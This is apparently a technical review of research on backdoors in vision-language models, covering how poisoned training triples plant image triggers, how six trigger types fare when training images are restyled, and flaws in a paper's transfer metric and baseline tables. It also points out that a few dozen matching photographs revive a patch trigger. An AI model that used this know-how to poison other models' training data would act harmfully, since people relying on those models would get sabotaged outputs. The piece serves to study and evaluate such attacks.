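# Cross-domain generalization of image-trigger backdoors in vision-language models

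## Image-trigger backdoors and the meaning of an image domain

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Research on cross-domain generalization examines whether a backdoor planted with one kind of image still works on another kind.

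A backdoored captioning model might describe photographs properly but answer "banana" whenever a small patch of fixed pixels appears in the picture. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used this target word when testing ten established attacks on VLMs under changes of image and text. If someone pastes the same patch onto an oil painting or a chest X-ray, the trigger stays the same while the rest of the image changes. The model might still answer "banana", or it might just describe the image.

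### The parts of a VLM and how they learn

A VLM that writes text usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a region. Connecting layers convert these vectors into a form that the language model can process. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose connection is a single matrix that converts each image feature into a vector of the same size as the language model's word vectors. Other models have more complex connections. Flamingo and its open counterpart OpenFlamingo, which Liang and colleagues used as their main test model, bring image features into the language model through cross-attention layers, while BLIP-2 uses a small module called the Q-Former.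 The models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which have up to 235 billion parameters, still use the same three-part design.

LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, a VLM that matches images with text but doesn't generate text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity between the image and text vectors of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of short descriptions, one per class, and chooses the closest. A backdoor in CLIP therefore causes it to match an image with the wrong text, rather than to generate the wrong text as LLaVA would.

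A generative model learns to follow requests through visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on triples of an image, an instruction and the desired answer. Liu and colleagues assembled 158,000 such samples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions. Text-only language models wrote the questions and answers from the captions and object positions, without receiving the images. The first stage of training updated only the connecting matrix, using 595,000 image-text pairs. The second updated the matrix and the language model together. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both stages. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the desired answer, given the image and the instruction.

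### How poisoned triples plant a backdoor

An attacker who can add to the tuning data takes some triples, puts the trigger on the image and replaces the answer with "banana". The rest of the data stays clean. Liang and colleagues write the resulting training objective as follows:

θ* = arg min over θ of [ λ · Σ(clean) L(f_θ(q, x), y) + (1 − λ) · Σ(poisoned) L(f_θ(q̂, x̂), yᵖ) ]

f_θ is the model with weights θ, q is an instruction, x is an image, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss. Hats mark inputs from the poisoned examples, and yᵖ is the attacker's answer. The first sum penalizes wrong answers on ordinary examples, and the second penalizes any answer other than "banana" on triggered ones. Training adjusts θ to minimize the weighted total. With the second sum alone, a model could minimize the loss by answering "banana" to every image. The clean examples penalize this, so the model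 learns to make its answer depend on whether the trigger is present.

The factor λ sets the balance between the two sums, but an attacker who only contributes data cannot choose it. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on VLMs, gives the clean and poisoned terms equal weight in this case because the attacker cannot interfere with training. In the formula above, this means λ = ½, which amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the pooled data. The attacker can then shift the balance only by changing the number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 50 in 1,000 is a rate of 5%.

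Small differences in the poisoning rate can determine whether a backdoor forms. *BackdoorVLM* includes an attack that makes LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer when a small patch appears in the image. The patch never produced the refusal at a poisoning rate of about 1%, but did so on 99.3% of triggered inputs at 5%. At the higher rate, tuning the vision encoder alone, the language model alone or the whole model each gave a success rate above 99%, although the choice mattered more for subtler goals, such as swapping one concept for another. Liang and colleagues instead tuned the connecting layers.

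Both sums in the objective run over the attacker's own dataset. If that dataset contains only photographs, no term involves a triggered painting, and the loss can reach its minimum regardless of how the model responds to one. Whether the backdoor also works on paintings depends on how the trained network generalizes, since the attacker has not trained for it directly.

### Attack success and clean performance

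The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. ASR alone overstates the trigger's effect if the model also gives that answer on untriggered inputs. In one *BackdoorVLM* experiment, a patch meant to make LLaVA-1.5 substitute one concept for another had an ASR of 17.1%. The same model gave the attacker's answer on 11.2% of untriggered inputs, so the patch accounts for about six percentage points.

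An attacker also wants the model to behave normally on inputs without the trigger. *FreqDoor* (2026), which presents an attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, lists this as a basic requirement and tests it on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Small open models like these are still the usual test subjects.

Captioning studies commonly measure clean performance with CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), which is designed to measure how closely a caption agrees with what most people write about the same image. It splits every caption into sequences of one to four words. A sequence gets more weight if it is frequent in the caption and less if it appears in the captions of many images. For each sequence length, the weights form a vector for each caption. The score is the cosine similarity between the model caption's vector and each human caption's vector, averaged over the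 human captions and then over the four lengths. CIDEr-D, the variant on COCO's evaluation server, also penalises repetition and mismatched length, and multiplies the result by 10.

Because of that factor, CIDEr scores written as percentages can exceed 100, and a CIDEr of 83% does not mean that 83% of the captions are right. The tables of Liang and colleagues are easy to misread in this way because they list CIDEr under the heading of accuracy. The score also depends strongly on the form of an answer. In *BackdoorVLM*, the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6 on COCO captions before any tuning and about 138 after tuning on data that included a backdoor, while its score on visual questions fell from 83.1 to 81.7. *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr can change a great deal with response format and style, so a change in CIDEr after tuning is weak evidence of a change in the model's vision.

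### Three things that "domain" can mean

The survey *Domain Generalization* (2021) defines domain shift as a difference in distribution between the training data (the source) and the test data (the target). For a backdoor, the source domain is the set of images on which the attacker planted the trigger, and the target domain is the set on which someone later tries it. This definition covers a change of art style, a change of photo collection and a change from cameras to X-ray machines. These shifts differ a lot in size, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

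A change of style alters how an image looks but keeps its content. The standard example is PACS, a dataset that Li, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). It has 9,991 images in seven categories, such as dogs, guitars and houses, and each category appears in photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier lost 20.2% of its performance on average when Li and colleagues tested it on a style it had not trained on. PACS images in different styles share a category but not a scene, so a sketched dog is a different dog from the photographed one. Liang and colleagues stayed closer to the original pictures by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw photographs in styles labelled Expressionism and Realism.

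Two datasets can differ even when both contain only photographs. Collections vary in who took the pictures, how they were selected and what usually appears in the middle of the frame. Networks can easily spot such differences, which people find hard to see. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes a network that identified which of three large web collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The same holds outside photography, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) cites a study that applied this test to 15 public collections of brain scans.

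A shift that a network can detect is not necessarily harmful. Li and colleagues measured an average drop of 10.0% between four photo collections, half the drop in PACS. Such a shift may not weaken a backdoor at all. Liang and colleagues used photographs close in distribution to COCO to plant a trigger that faintly covers the whole image, and it succeeded on 97.62% of COCO images and 99.50% of images from Flickr30K, another photo collection. In one of their experiments with the small patch, however, the same model had a clean CIDEr score of about 83 on COCO and 41 on Flickr30K. Some of that gap probably comes from how the human captions are written rather than from the pictures.

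The largest shift changes both subject matter and imaging method. A supplement to *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) ranks four specialised collections by their distance from ordinary photographs. Crop-disease pictures are natural images with a narrow subject. Satellite views show natural scenes in colour but have no perspective. Skin-lesion images have neither perspective nor a natural scene. Chest X-rays also lack both, and they have only one colour channel instead of three. This loss of colour affects triggers, because a yellow patch turns grey if the attacker adds it before the X-ray is converted to grey, but is the only coloured thing in the picture if the attacker adds it afterwards.

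VLMs do badly on some of these images. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, found that Qwen2.5-VL and another model, GroundingDINO, had under 2% accuracy at locating objects in difficult medical image sets without further training. Locating objects is a different task from captioning, but the result suggests that backdoor tests on X-rays could be hard to interpret. If the model already gives poor answers on X-rays, a missing "banana" could mean that the trigger failed or that the model handles the whole image badly. Testers need the clean score on the same images to distinguish the two.

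### Why the direction matters

The difficulty of generalizing between photographs and sketches depends on the direction. Li and colleagues trained a simple baseline on three of the four PACS domains and tested it on the fourth. It classified 87.7% of images correctly when photographs were held out and 54.1% when sketches were. This is likely because the network had already been trained on a large photo collection, so the held-out photographs were less new to it than the held-out sketches. VLMs whose vision encoders were trained mostly on web images may well also generalize better to photographs than to sketches.

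In the backdoor experiments of Liang and colleagues, the attacker trains on restyled images and the test images are photographs, the reverse of the banana case above. With a poisoning rate of 5%, the small patch succeeded on 7.68% of COCO photographs after training on Expressionism images and on 14.32% after training on Realism images. CIDEr on clean COCO photographs stayed near 83 in both cases, compared with 87 after tuning on unaltered pictures, so the captioning ability transferred almost fully but the backdoor mostly did not. The 7.68% figure is not the chance that a patch planted on photographs works on a painting, because that is a separate experiment with a different starting point and clean baseline.

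### Who has reason to care

An attacker who supplies poisoned data often does not know what images users will submit. Liang and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker has no knowledge of the user's test data. In the 2024 version of their paper, the attacker also lacks access to the original training data and has to build an instruction set from other material. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, also treats the lack of original training data as the practical case, and presents an attack, VLOOD, that works with data from a different distribution. The attacker's ignorance would give users some protection if backdoors seldom survived a change of domain, but if some triggers survive it easily, that protection depends on which trigger the attacker picked.

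The same uncertainty affects anyone who checks a model before use. Suppose a hospital downloads an open VLM to use on X-rays, suspects that a particular patch is a trigger, and tests it on a few hundred COCO photographs. An ASR as low as 8% would be little evidence against a backdoor that someone had planted on X-rays.

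## How transfer between image domains is tested and scored

Measuring transfer requires two sets of images that differ in a known way, and a baseline for how often the trigger works when they don't differ. Much of the evidence on generative VLMs comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues planted backdoors using restyled pictures and tried the triggers on ordinary photographs. Of the paper's two main versions, the one from June 2024, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), has a table of baselines, without which the scores are hard to interpret. The 2025 conference version shows these baselines only as a graph.

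### Restyling the training images

Liang and colleagues started with LADD, a captioning subset of the instruction dataset MIMIC-IT. Each example has a photograph from COCO, a request to describe it, and a caption. They changed the photographs with Stable Diffusion's image-to-image mode, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise is added, and therefore how much of the original remains. In their supplement, they describe resizing each picture to a resolution such as 512 × 512 pixels, restyling it at strength 0.5, and returning it to its original size. At this setting, a photograph of a sheep in a pen should still show a sheep in a pen, but with different colours and textures.

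They made two restyled sets this way, "Expressionism" with the prompt "vibrant colors, simplified forms, expressive brushwork" and "Realism" with the prompt "cold color palette, muted colors, detailed, 8k". Neither prompt names an art movement. The "Realism" prompt asks for a marked change of colour, so its images may be less like photographs, and transfer to them harder, than the label suggests.

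The requests and captions stayed the same, so the restyled and original training sets differ only in their pictures. This control is useful but imperfect, because a generator working at medium strength can also alter or remove objects, making the old caption fit the new picture less well.

### Planting the trigger and trying it

The main tests used a version of OpenFlamingo with a CLIP vision encoder and a language model of about one billion parameters. The attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the restyled examples and replaces their captions with sentences about a banana, drawn from 80 templates. Because the trigger is added after the restyling, the generator doesn't redraw it. The model is then tuned for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16.

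Liang and colleagues then put the same kind of trigger on photographs from COCO and Flickr30K and counted how often the model's caption mentioned a banana. For the baseline, they repeated the procedure with the original LADD photographs as training images. Both runs use the same test photographs, so any difficulty in those photographs affects both results.

Some COCO photographs contain real bananas, so a correct caption can be counted as a successful attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of the attacks in Liang and colleagues' baseline table had success rates between 0.66% and 0.74% on COCO and zero on Flickr30K. The COCO successes are probably correct captions. WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, had a COCO rate of 0.84% after training on Expressionism images, about what one would expect from a model with no working backdoor.

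Because the shift runs only from restyled images to photographs, success rates exist for just two of the four possible combinations of training and test images:

| Backdoor planted on | Trigger tried on | Result for the small patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Photographs | 99.52% on COCO |
| Expressionism images | Photographs | 7.68% on COCO |
| Expressionism images | Expressionism images | Example images only, no rate |
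| Photographs | Expressionism images | Not reported |

The examples in the third row are heat maps that Liang and colleagues made with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the model's output changes. They conclude from the maps that the patch activates the backdoor on restyled images but not on photographs. This supports calling the patch's result a failure of transfer, although a success rate would have been much stronger evidence than a few pictures.

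Most of the other triggers lack even this much evidence, so a low score could mean either that the backdoor never formed on the restyled images or that it formed and failed to carry over. The first is plausible for WaNet. When the training images were photographs, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased its success rate on COCO from 0.70% to 70.22%. If restyled images make the warp even somewhat harder to learn, 5% might no longer be enough for the backdoor to form.

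### How different the restyled images are

Liang and colleagues quantify the shift with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of | F_restyled(x) − F_original(x) |

Here F(x) is the share of a dataset's image-text pairs whose similarity is at or below x. Similarity is the cosine between the CLIP vectors of the image and its text. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A D of 0.60 means that the two shares differ by 60 percentage points at some value of x, for example if 20% of the original pairs and 80% of the restyled pairs have a similarity at or below it.

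The two restyled sets have values of 0.604 and 0.597. Four other sets, in which a language model shortened or lengthened the questions or answers, have values from 0.137 to 0.392. By this measure, restyling the pictures was the largest change in the study, and the two styles are practically tied. If each set had 10,000 pairs, sampling chance would typically move such a value by about 0.006, nearly as much as the 0.007 gap between the styles.

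Several attacks did worse after training on Realism images than after training on Expressionism images. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a greater distributional mismatch in the Realism set, and in the June 2024 version they also report that Realism had the largest KS value. But a KS difference of 0.007 is a poor explanation for the results of LowFrequency, an attack that hides its trigger in the broad, slowly varying components of an image. Its success on COCO was 51.48% after Expressionism training and 1.00% after Realism training. The small patch, by contrast, did somewhat better after Realism training.

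Realism may well be further from photographs in some respect that affects LowFrequency. The KS statistic as used here could not detect that, because it is computed from a single number per pair, the agreement between picture and text. Two sets of images could have entirely different colours and textures and still match their captions equally well, and D would then be 0. Comparing the images' colours or frequencies would test the explanation more directly.

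The p-values that the June 2024 version reports alongside the KS statistic don't help much either. A p-value indicates whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, and in a large dataset it will be close to zero even when the difference is small. This dataset was fairly large, since rewriting the answers alone involved 40,000 sentences.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that shifts made with a diffusion model may not reflect the variety of real ones. Their supplement includes a small check using ImageNet-C, a benchmark of computer-generated image corruptions. Blended, an attack that lays a faint noise pattern over the whole image, succeeded on 95% to 100% of images across four corruptions. The success rate of LowFrequency ranged from 3% under random noise and snow to 50% under motion blur. This agrees with the main finding that some triggers are much more sensitive to image changes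 than others. But Liang and colleagues don't specify whether they corrupted the training images or the test images, so the check doesn't help with the question of direction.

### The ASR-G score

Raw success rates are hard to compare across attacks, because some attacks are weak even without a shift. Liang and colleagues therefore define a normalized score, ASR-G:

ASR-G = min[ 1 + (ASR_Dk − ASR_Dt) / max(ASR_Dk, ASR_Dt), 1 ]

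They describe ASR_Dk and ASR_Dt as the success rates on the attacker's dataset and the user's dataset, and say that higher scores mean better generalization. Taken literally, this can't be right. If a trigger works on 99% of the attacker's restyled images and none of the user's photographs, the fraction is 99/99 = 1, the sum is 2, and the cap reduces the score to 1. A complete failure to transfer would therefore get the best possible score, while an attack that worked better on the user's images than on the attacker's would get a lower one.

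The published scores make sense if the subscripts refer to training data. Let s be the success rate on the test photographs after training on restyled images, and let b be the success rate on the same photographs after training on the original images. Putting s in place of ASR_Dk and b in place of ASR_Dt gives two cases:

- If s is less than b, the larger of the two is b, and the score is 1 + (s − b)/b = s/b.
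- If s is equal to or greater than b, the sum is at least 1, and the cap makes the score 1.

ASR-G is the fraction of the baseline success that remains after the training images change, with a maximum of 1. BadNets, the small-patch attack, has an ASR-G of 7.68/99.52 = 0.08 on COCO after Expressionism training, which matches the published value.

One match doesn't settle how the score is calculated, because dividing success on photographs by success on restyled images, a more natural definition of transfer, would also give about 0.08 if the patch worked on nearly all restyled images. Weaker attacks are more informative. InputAware, which generates a different sparse pattern for each image, succeeded on 32.70% of COCO photographs after Expressionism training and has a score of 0.61, which implies a baseline of about 53%. Liang and colleagues reported 53.20% for original training in June 2024.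 Allowing for rounding, every score in the conference paper's table of image-shift results agrees with the June 2024 baselines in this way, except the one for LowFrequency after Expressionism training.

The text offers some support too. The conference version elsewhere uses ASR_Dt for success after training on the original LADD data, and describes these results as a reference for the shifted cases. The June 2024 formula has the same fraction without the added 1 or the cap, and its second term refers to the original instruction dataset:

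ASR-G (June 2024) = (ASR_Dk − ASR_Do) / max(ASR_Dk, ASR_Do)

This older score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. BadNets scored −0.92 on COCO, which becomes 0.08 on the later scale after adding 1. Scores from the two versions can be compared only after converting them to the same scale, because a score near 0 was a good result for the attacker in 2024 and a very bad one in 2025.

### The wrong baseline for LowFrequency

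LowFrequency has a published score of 0.73 on both COCO and Flickr30K after Expressionism training. Its own baselines in the June 2024 table are 90.52% and 94.60%, which give different results:

- On COCO, 51.48/90.52 = 0.57.
- On Flickr30K, 59.20/94.60 = 0.63.

The published figures appear if one divides by WaNet's baselines instead, since 51.48/70.22 and 59.20/81.30 both round to 0.73.

The baselines for LowFrequency and WaNet seem to have been swapped in the June 2024 experiments with rewritten answers. Liang and colleagues give LowFrequency a score of 0.24 on COCO after training on shortened answers, which matches its 92.50% success rate only if the score is calculated from WaNet's baseline. WaNet's score of 0.04 in the same experiment matches only if LowFrequency's baseline is used. In one case, the swap changes the sign of the result. With lengthened answers, LowFrequency has a published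 score of 0.13 on COCO, but its success rate fell from 90.52% to 80.88%, which would give a score of −0.11.

The baseline table may have the wrong labels and the right scores, but this seems less likely. The same baselines appear under the same names in a second table, and the text describes WaNet as one of the weaker attacks. LowFrequency also remained stronger than WaNet when only 20% of the training images were restyled.

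The main comparison still holds after the correction. LowFrequency's mean score after Expressionism training drops from 0.73 to 0.60, still far above its 0.01 after Realism training. WaNet's image-shift scores hardly change, because its success was below 1% in every case. But the correction affects close rankings. On COCO, LowFrequency goes from clearly ahead of InputAware's 0.61 to slightly behind it.

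The table below compares the published scores with the ratio s/b, calculated from each attack's own baseline without a cap. All rows use Expressionism as the training domain. The DualKey attack combines a patch optimized in advance with a trigger word in the question.

| Attack and test set | Success after restyled training | Success after original training | June 2024 score | 2025 score | Ratio s/b |
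| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets, COCO | 7.68% | 99.52% | −0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| LowFrequency, COCO | 51.48% | 90.52% | −0.27 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| LowFrequency, Flickr30K | 59.20% | 94.60% | −0.27 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DualKey, COCO | 97.36% | 76.72% | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| DualKey, Flickr30K | 96.90% | 87.30% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

### Limits of the score

A backdoor can have a high ASR-G without being dangerous. An attack that succeeded 2% of the time after both kinds of training would score a perfect 1. The real results show a milder version of this problem. With the corrected baseline, InputAware scores higher than LowFrequency on COCO (0.61 against 0.57), although it produced the attacker's answer on 32.70% of photographs, compared with 51.48% for LowFrequency. These success rates presumably matter more to a user than ASR-G does.

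Averaging scores across test sets also hides differences between them. After Expressionism training, InputAware had a mean score of 0.39, but it scored 0.61 on COCO and 0.16 on Flickr30K, where its success rate was only 7.90%. Both test sets consist of everyday photographs, so the gap is a reason to be careful about describing either result as transfer to photographs in general.

On COCO, DualKey worked about 21 percentage points better after training on Expressionism-style images than after training on the original images. The June 2024 score shows this gain as a positive number, but the later score is capped at 1.00, which is also the score when nothing changes. The gain may not mean that restyled images helped the attack, because the baseline may have come from an unlucky training run.

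There is some evidence for this in a set of experiments where Liang and colleagues mixed restyled and original images in different proportions. Each proportion required a separate training run. DualKey's success on COCO varied as follows:

| Share of restyled images | Expressionism | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (baseline) | 76.72% | 76.72% |
| 20% | 1.20% | 29.14% |
| 60% | 30.14% | 16.92% |
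| 80% | 55.76% | 91.20% |
| 90% | 63.96% | 60.02% |
| 98% | 99.34% | 1.24% |
| 100% | 97.36% | 39.94% |

DualKey's success probably depends heavily on chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, because the domain shift itself doesn't easily explain the results. Replacing a fifth of the photographs with Expressionism images nearly eliminated the backdoor, but replacing almost all of them made it stronger than before. In the Realism column, success jumped from 1.24% to 39.94% when the last 2% of original images were removed. Blended's success rate on COCO stayed between 97.85% and 99.82% across all the same mixtures.

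If that is right, we can learn very little from DualKey's score of 0.52 on COCO after Realism training. The score would have been 0.02 using the run with 98% restyled images and 1 using the run with 80%. The numerator and denominator of the ratio each come from a single reported result, without error bars or repeated runs.

The number of test images is a much smaller source of error. The success rates are mostly multiples of 0.02% on COCO and 0.1% on Flickr30K, which suggests about 5,000 and 1,000 test photographs. With 5,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error is at most about 1.4 percentage points. That margin covers only the choice of test photographs for one trained model, and a second model trained the same way could differ by far more. Training several models per attack and reporting the raw success rates next to ASR-G would show which differences between triggers are real.

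## How far attack success falls for each kind of trigger

Restyling the training images nearly eliminated some backdoors and barely affected others, depending on the trigger. Liang and colleagues compared six image triggers that differ in several respects, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

### The six triggers

Liang and colleagues sort the triggers into three types. A static trigger is a fixed pattern that depends on neither the image nor the model:

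x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − m) + τ ⊙ m

Here x is the clean image, τ is the pattern, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the mask m sets how much of the pattern replaces the image at each pixel. BadNets and Blended are static.

BadNets replaces a 16 × 16 pixel square with random noise. The square would cover about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, the usual input size for the vision encoder in these tests. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack on image classifiers, starting with one for handwritten digits. The original attack kept the patch in one spot, but Liang and colleagues placed it randomly in each image.

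Blended mixes a full-size noise image τ into the picture x at 20% opacity, giving x̂ = 0.8x + 0.2τ. The method comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which considers an attacker who can only add a few poisoned examples to the training data. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses BadNets, Blended and WaNet as test attacks, but its version of Blended uses a picture of Hello Kitty instead of noise.

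A content-aware trigger is an alteration computed from the image. LowFrequency changes an image's frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness and colour vary across it. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) proposed a smooth trigger that leaves no high-frequency artifacts. Liang and colleagues use a perturbation of magnitude 50 at coordinates [31, 31] in a 32 × 32 window. If these coordinates count frequencies from zero, they mark the fastest variation in the window, so the trigger may be less smooth than a low-frequency trigger should be.

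*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding a pattern. The method randomly shifts the points of a coarse grid, smooths these shifts into a warp for the whole image, and applies the same warp to every poisoned image. Nguyen and Tran found the effect almost invisible with fewer than six grid points per side and a strength below 0.75. Liang and colleagues used four points per side and a strength of 0.5. Training also includes images with slightly different warps and correct answers, because without them the networks learned pixel-level artifacts instead of the warp.

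A model-adaptive trigger is a pattern optimised against a particular model. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces InputAware, which trains a second network alongside the victim model to generate a different pattern for each image. Some training images carry a pattern made for another image and keep their correct answer, so the victim model learns to ignore mismatched patterns. In the tests on OpenFlamingo, the pattern covered about 3% of the image.

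DualKey needs both a patch in the image and a word in the question. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) optimised the patch so that an object detector would respond to it strongly, and used "consider" as the word. Liang and colleagues kept the word but used a 16 × 16 patch in the centre of the image, optimised to match the phrase "This is a yellow banana" according to CLIP.

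### Results after training on restyled images

The following results are for OpenFlamingo on COCO photographs, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. "Original" means training on unaltered photographs, and the CIDEr scores are for photographs without a trigger.

| Trigger | Type | Success, original | Success, Expressionism | Success, Realism | CIDEr, original | CIDEr, Expressionism | CIDEr, Realism |
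| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Static | 99.52% | 7.68% | 14.32% | 89.07 | 82.98 | 82.91 |
| Blended | Static | 99.82% | 99.20% | 98.42% | 89.82 | 83.29 | 83.57 |
| LowFrequency | Content-aware | 90.52% | 51.48% | 1.00% | 88.65 | 82.91 | 82.90 |
| WaNet | Content-aware | 70.22% | 0.84% | 0.86% | 90.51 | 83.70 | 82.38 |
| InputAware | Model-adaptive | 53.20% | 32.70% | 7.50% | 89.35 | 83.48 | 81.77 |
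| DualKey | Model-adaptive | 76.72% | 97.36% | 39.94% | 84.96 | 82.62 | 84.01 |

BadNets and Blended were almost equally successful after original training, but restyling lowered BadNets' success rate by at least 85 percentage points and Blended's by at most 1.4. WaNet's remaining successes, and LowFrequency's after Realism training, are probably just correct captions of images that contain bananas.

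Clean captioning suffered much less. CIDEr fell by about 6 to 8 points for every trigger except DualKey, which started lower and lost less than 3. All the restyled models also scored higher on COCO photographs than OpenFlamingo did before tuning (about 74), so a general failure to handle photographs can't explain why the attacks produced "banana" less often.

On Flickr30K, the attack success rate for BadNets was 12.60% after Expressionism training and 22.50% after Realism training. The corresponding rates for Blended were 98.70% and 96.90%, and both rates for WaNet were below 1%. LowFrequency's success again depended on the style, at 59.20% after Expressionism training and 0.10% after Realism training. The main difference from COCO is that InputAware's success after Expressionism training was much lower on Flickr30K.

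DualKey's results are a poor measure of how well an image trigger transfers, because the trigger word stays the same when the pictures change. Walmer and colleagues found that models could rely too heavily on this word. With a plain coloured patch, the word alone activated the backdoor on 22.69% of questions, but this fell to 1.09% with their best optimised patch. A backdoor that used only the word succeeded every time. Liang and colleagues report success only with both keys present, so the word might account for much of the 97.36% after Expressionism training. The word can't fully explain DualKey's results, though, since it was also present in the training runs where success was close to 1%.

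The patch's failure may also be specific to certain models. Liang and colleagues give ASR-G scores, which measure the fraction of baseline success that remains after the shift, for two other models. One is Otter, which has the same vision encoder and language model as their OpenFlamingo. The other is BLIP-2, which has a different encoder and a larger language model. The style headings in this comparison appear to be swapped, because the OpenFlamingo scores agree with the main results only if "Realism" and "Expressionism" trade places. With that correction, the scores are as follows:

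| Trigger | Otter, Expressionism | Otter, Realism | BLIP-2, Expressionism | BLIP-2, Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Otter behaves much like OpenFlamingo, as expected given how similar the models are. On BLIP-2, the patch kept nearly all of its success after Expressionism training and almost none after Realism training. The two shifts had similar measured sizes, and without repeated runs it's unclear whether the style or chance caused the difference. Of these triggers, only Blended had a consistent result across models.

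There is also some evidence that the patch is less reliable than Blended even without a deliberate shift. In captioning tests on BLIP-2, *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) reports 100% success for Blended on COCO, Flickr30K and the smaller Flickr8K, compared with 94.7%, 92.4% and 70.9% for the patch.

### Mixing restyled and original images

The results so far are for an attacker who has only restyled images. Liang and colleagues also replaced between 20% and 98% of the original training images with restyled ones and trained a new model for each mixture, keeping the poisoning rate at 5%. The table shows attack success on COCO for every trigger except DualKey, with Expressionism before the slash and Realism after it.

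| Restyled share | BadNets | Blended | LowFrequency | WaNet | InputAware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.52% | 99.82% | 90.52% | 70.22% | 53.20% |
| 20% | 99.52% / 99.50% | 99.54% / 99.36% | 90.52% / 90.50% | 83.18% / 88.28% | 55.08% / 54.94% |
| 60% | 99.22% / 93.76% | 99.56% / 99.52% | 92.72% / 91.66% | 45.22% / 67.12% | 13.50% / 6.46% |
| 80% | 98.58% / 91.30% | 99.66% / 99.32% | 90.82% / 82.30% | 11.40% / 6.28% | 23.56% / 5.44% |
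| 90% | 92.63% / 85.96% | 99.32% / 98.88% | 90.08% / 76.70% | 3.38% / 1.66% | 32.03% / 5.60% |
| 98% | 87.56% / 44.50% | 97.85% / 98.74% | 76.72% / 66.90% | 0.98% / 1.04% | 33.25% / 3.10% |
| 100% | 7.68% / 14.32% | 99.20% / 98.42% | 51.48% / 1.00% | 0.84% / 0.86% | 32.70% / 7.50% |

Some figures in the 20% row may be copying errors. The BadNets and LowFrequency values in that row are nearly the same as at 0%, but Liang and colleagues reported 98.20% and 94.24% for the Expressionism mixture in June 2024. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

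For BadNets, most of the loss comes from removing the last 2% of original photographs. With 98% Expressionism images and 2% originals, the patch worked on 87.56% of COCO images, compared with 7.68% when there were no originals. With Realism images, the same change reduced success from 44.50% to 14.32%. LowFrequency fell further than BadNets with Realism, from 66.90% to 1.00%.

That 2% is probably only 400 to 800 photographs. Liang and colleagues rewrote 40,000 answers for two altered versions of the training set, which suggests that the set has between 20,000 and 40,000 examples. If poisoned examples were equally common among restyled and original images, only about 20 to 40 photographs carried the trigger. An attacker who expects users to submit everyday photographs could easily collect that many.

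The photographs don't have to come from the same collection as the user's images, either. With 2% original COCO pictures in the training mixture, BadNets succeeded on 98.30% of Flickr30K images after Expressionism training and 68.10% after Realism training, both higher than on COCO. The patch's poor transfer therefore gives little protection to users whose images resemble those freely available online. Users with unusual images might be safer, because an attacker would find it harder to get even a few dozen similar ones.

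A few matching images don't restore the success of every trigger. With 20% originals, WaNet succeeded on 11.40% of COCO images in the Expressionism mixture and 6.28% in the Realism mixture. It became reasonably effective only when originals made up 40%. InputAware hardly benefited from the originals in the Realism mixtures until they were 80% of the data.

Liang and colleagues argue that Realism is the harder style for BadNets because the patch's attack success was lower with 90% Realism images (85.96%) than with 98% Expressionism images (87.56%). A 1.6-point gap between single training runs is weak evidence. The comparison at 98% is more convincing, with attack success 43 points lower for Realism, but at 100% it is higher for Realism. Realism may make the patch fail earlier as the share of original images shrinks, without making it fail more completely when none remain.

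### DualKey and the noise between training runs

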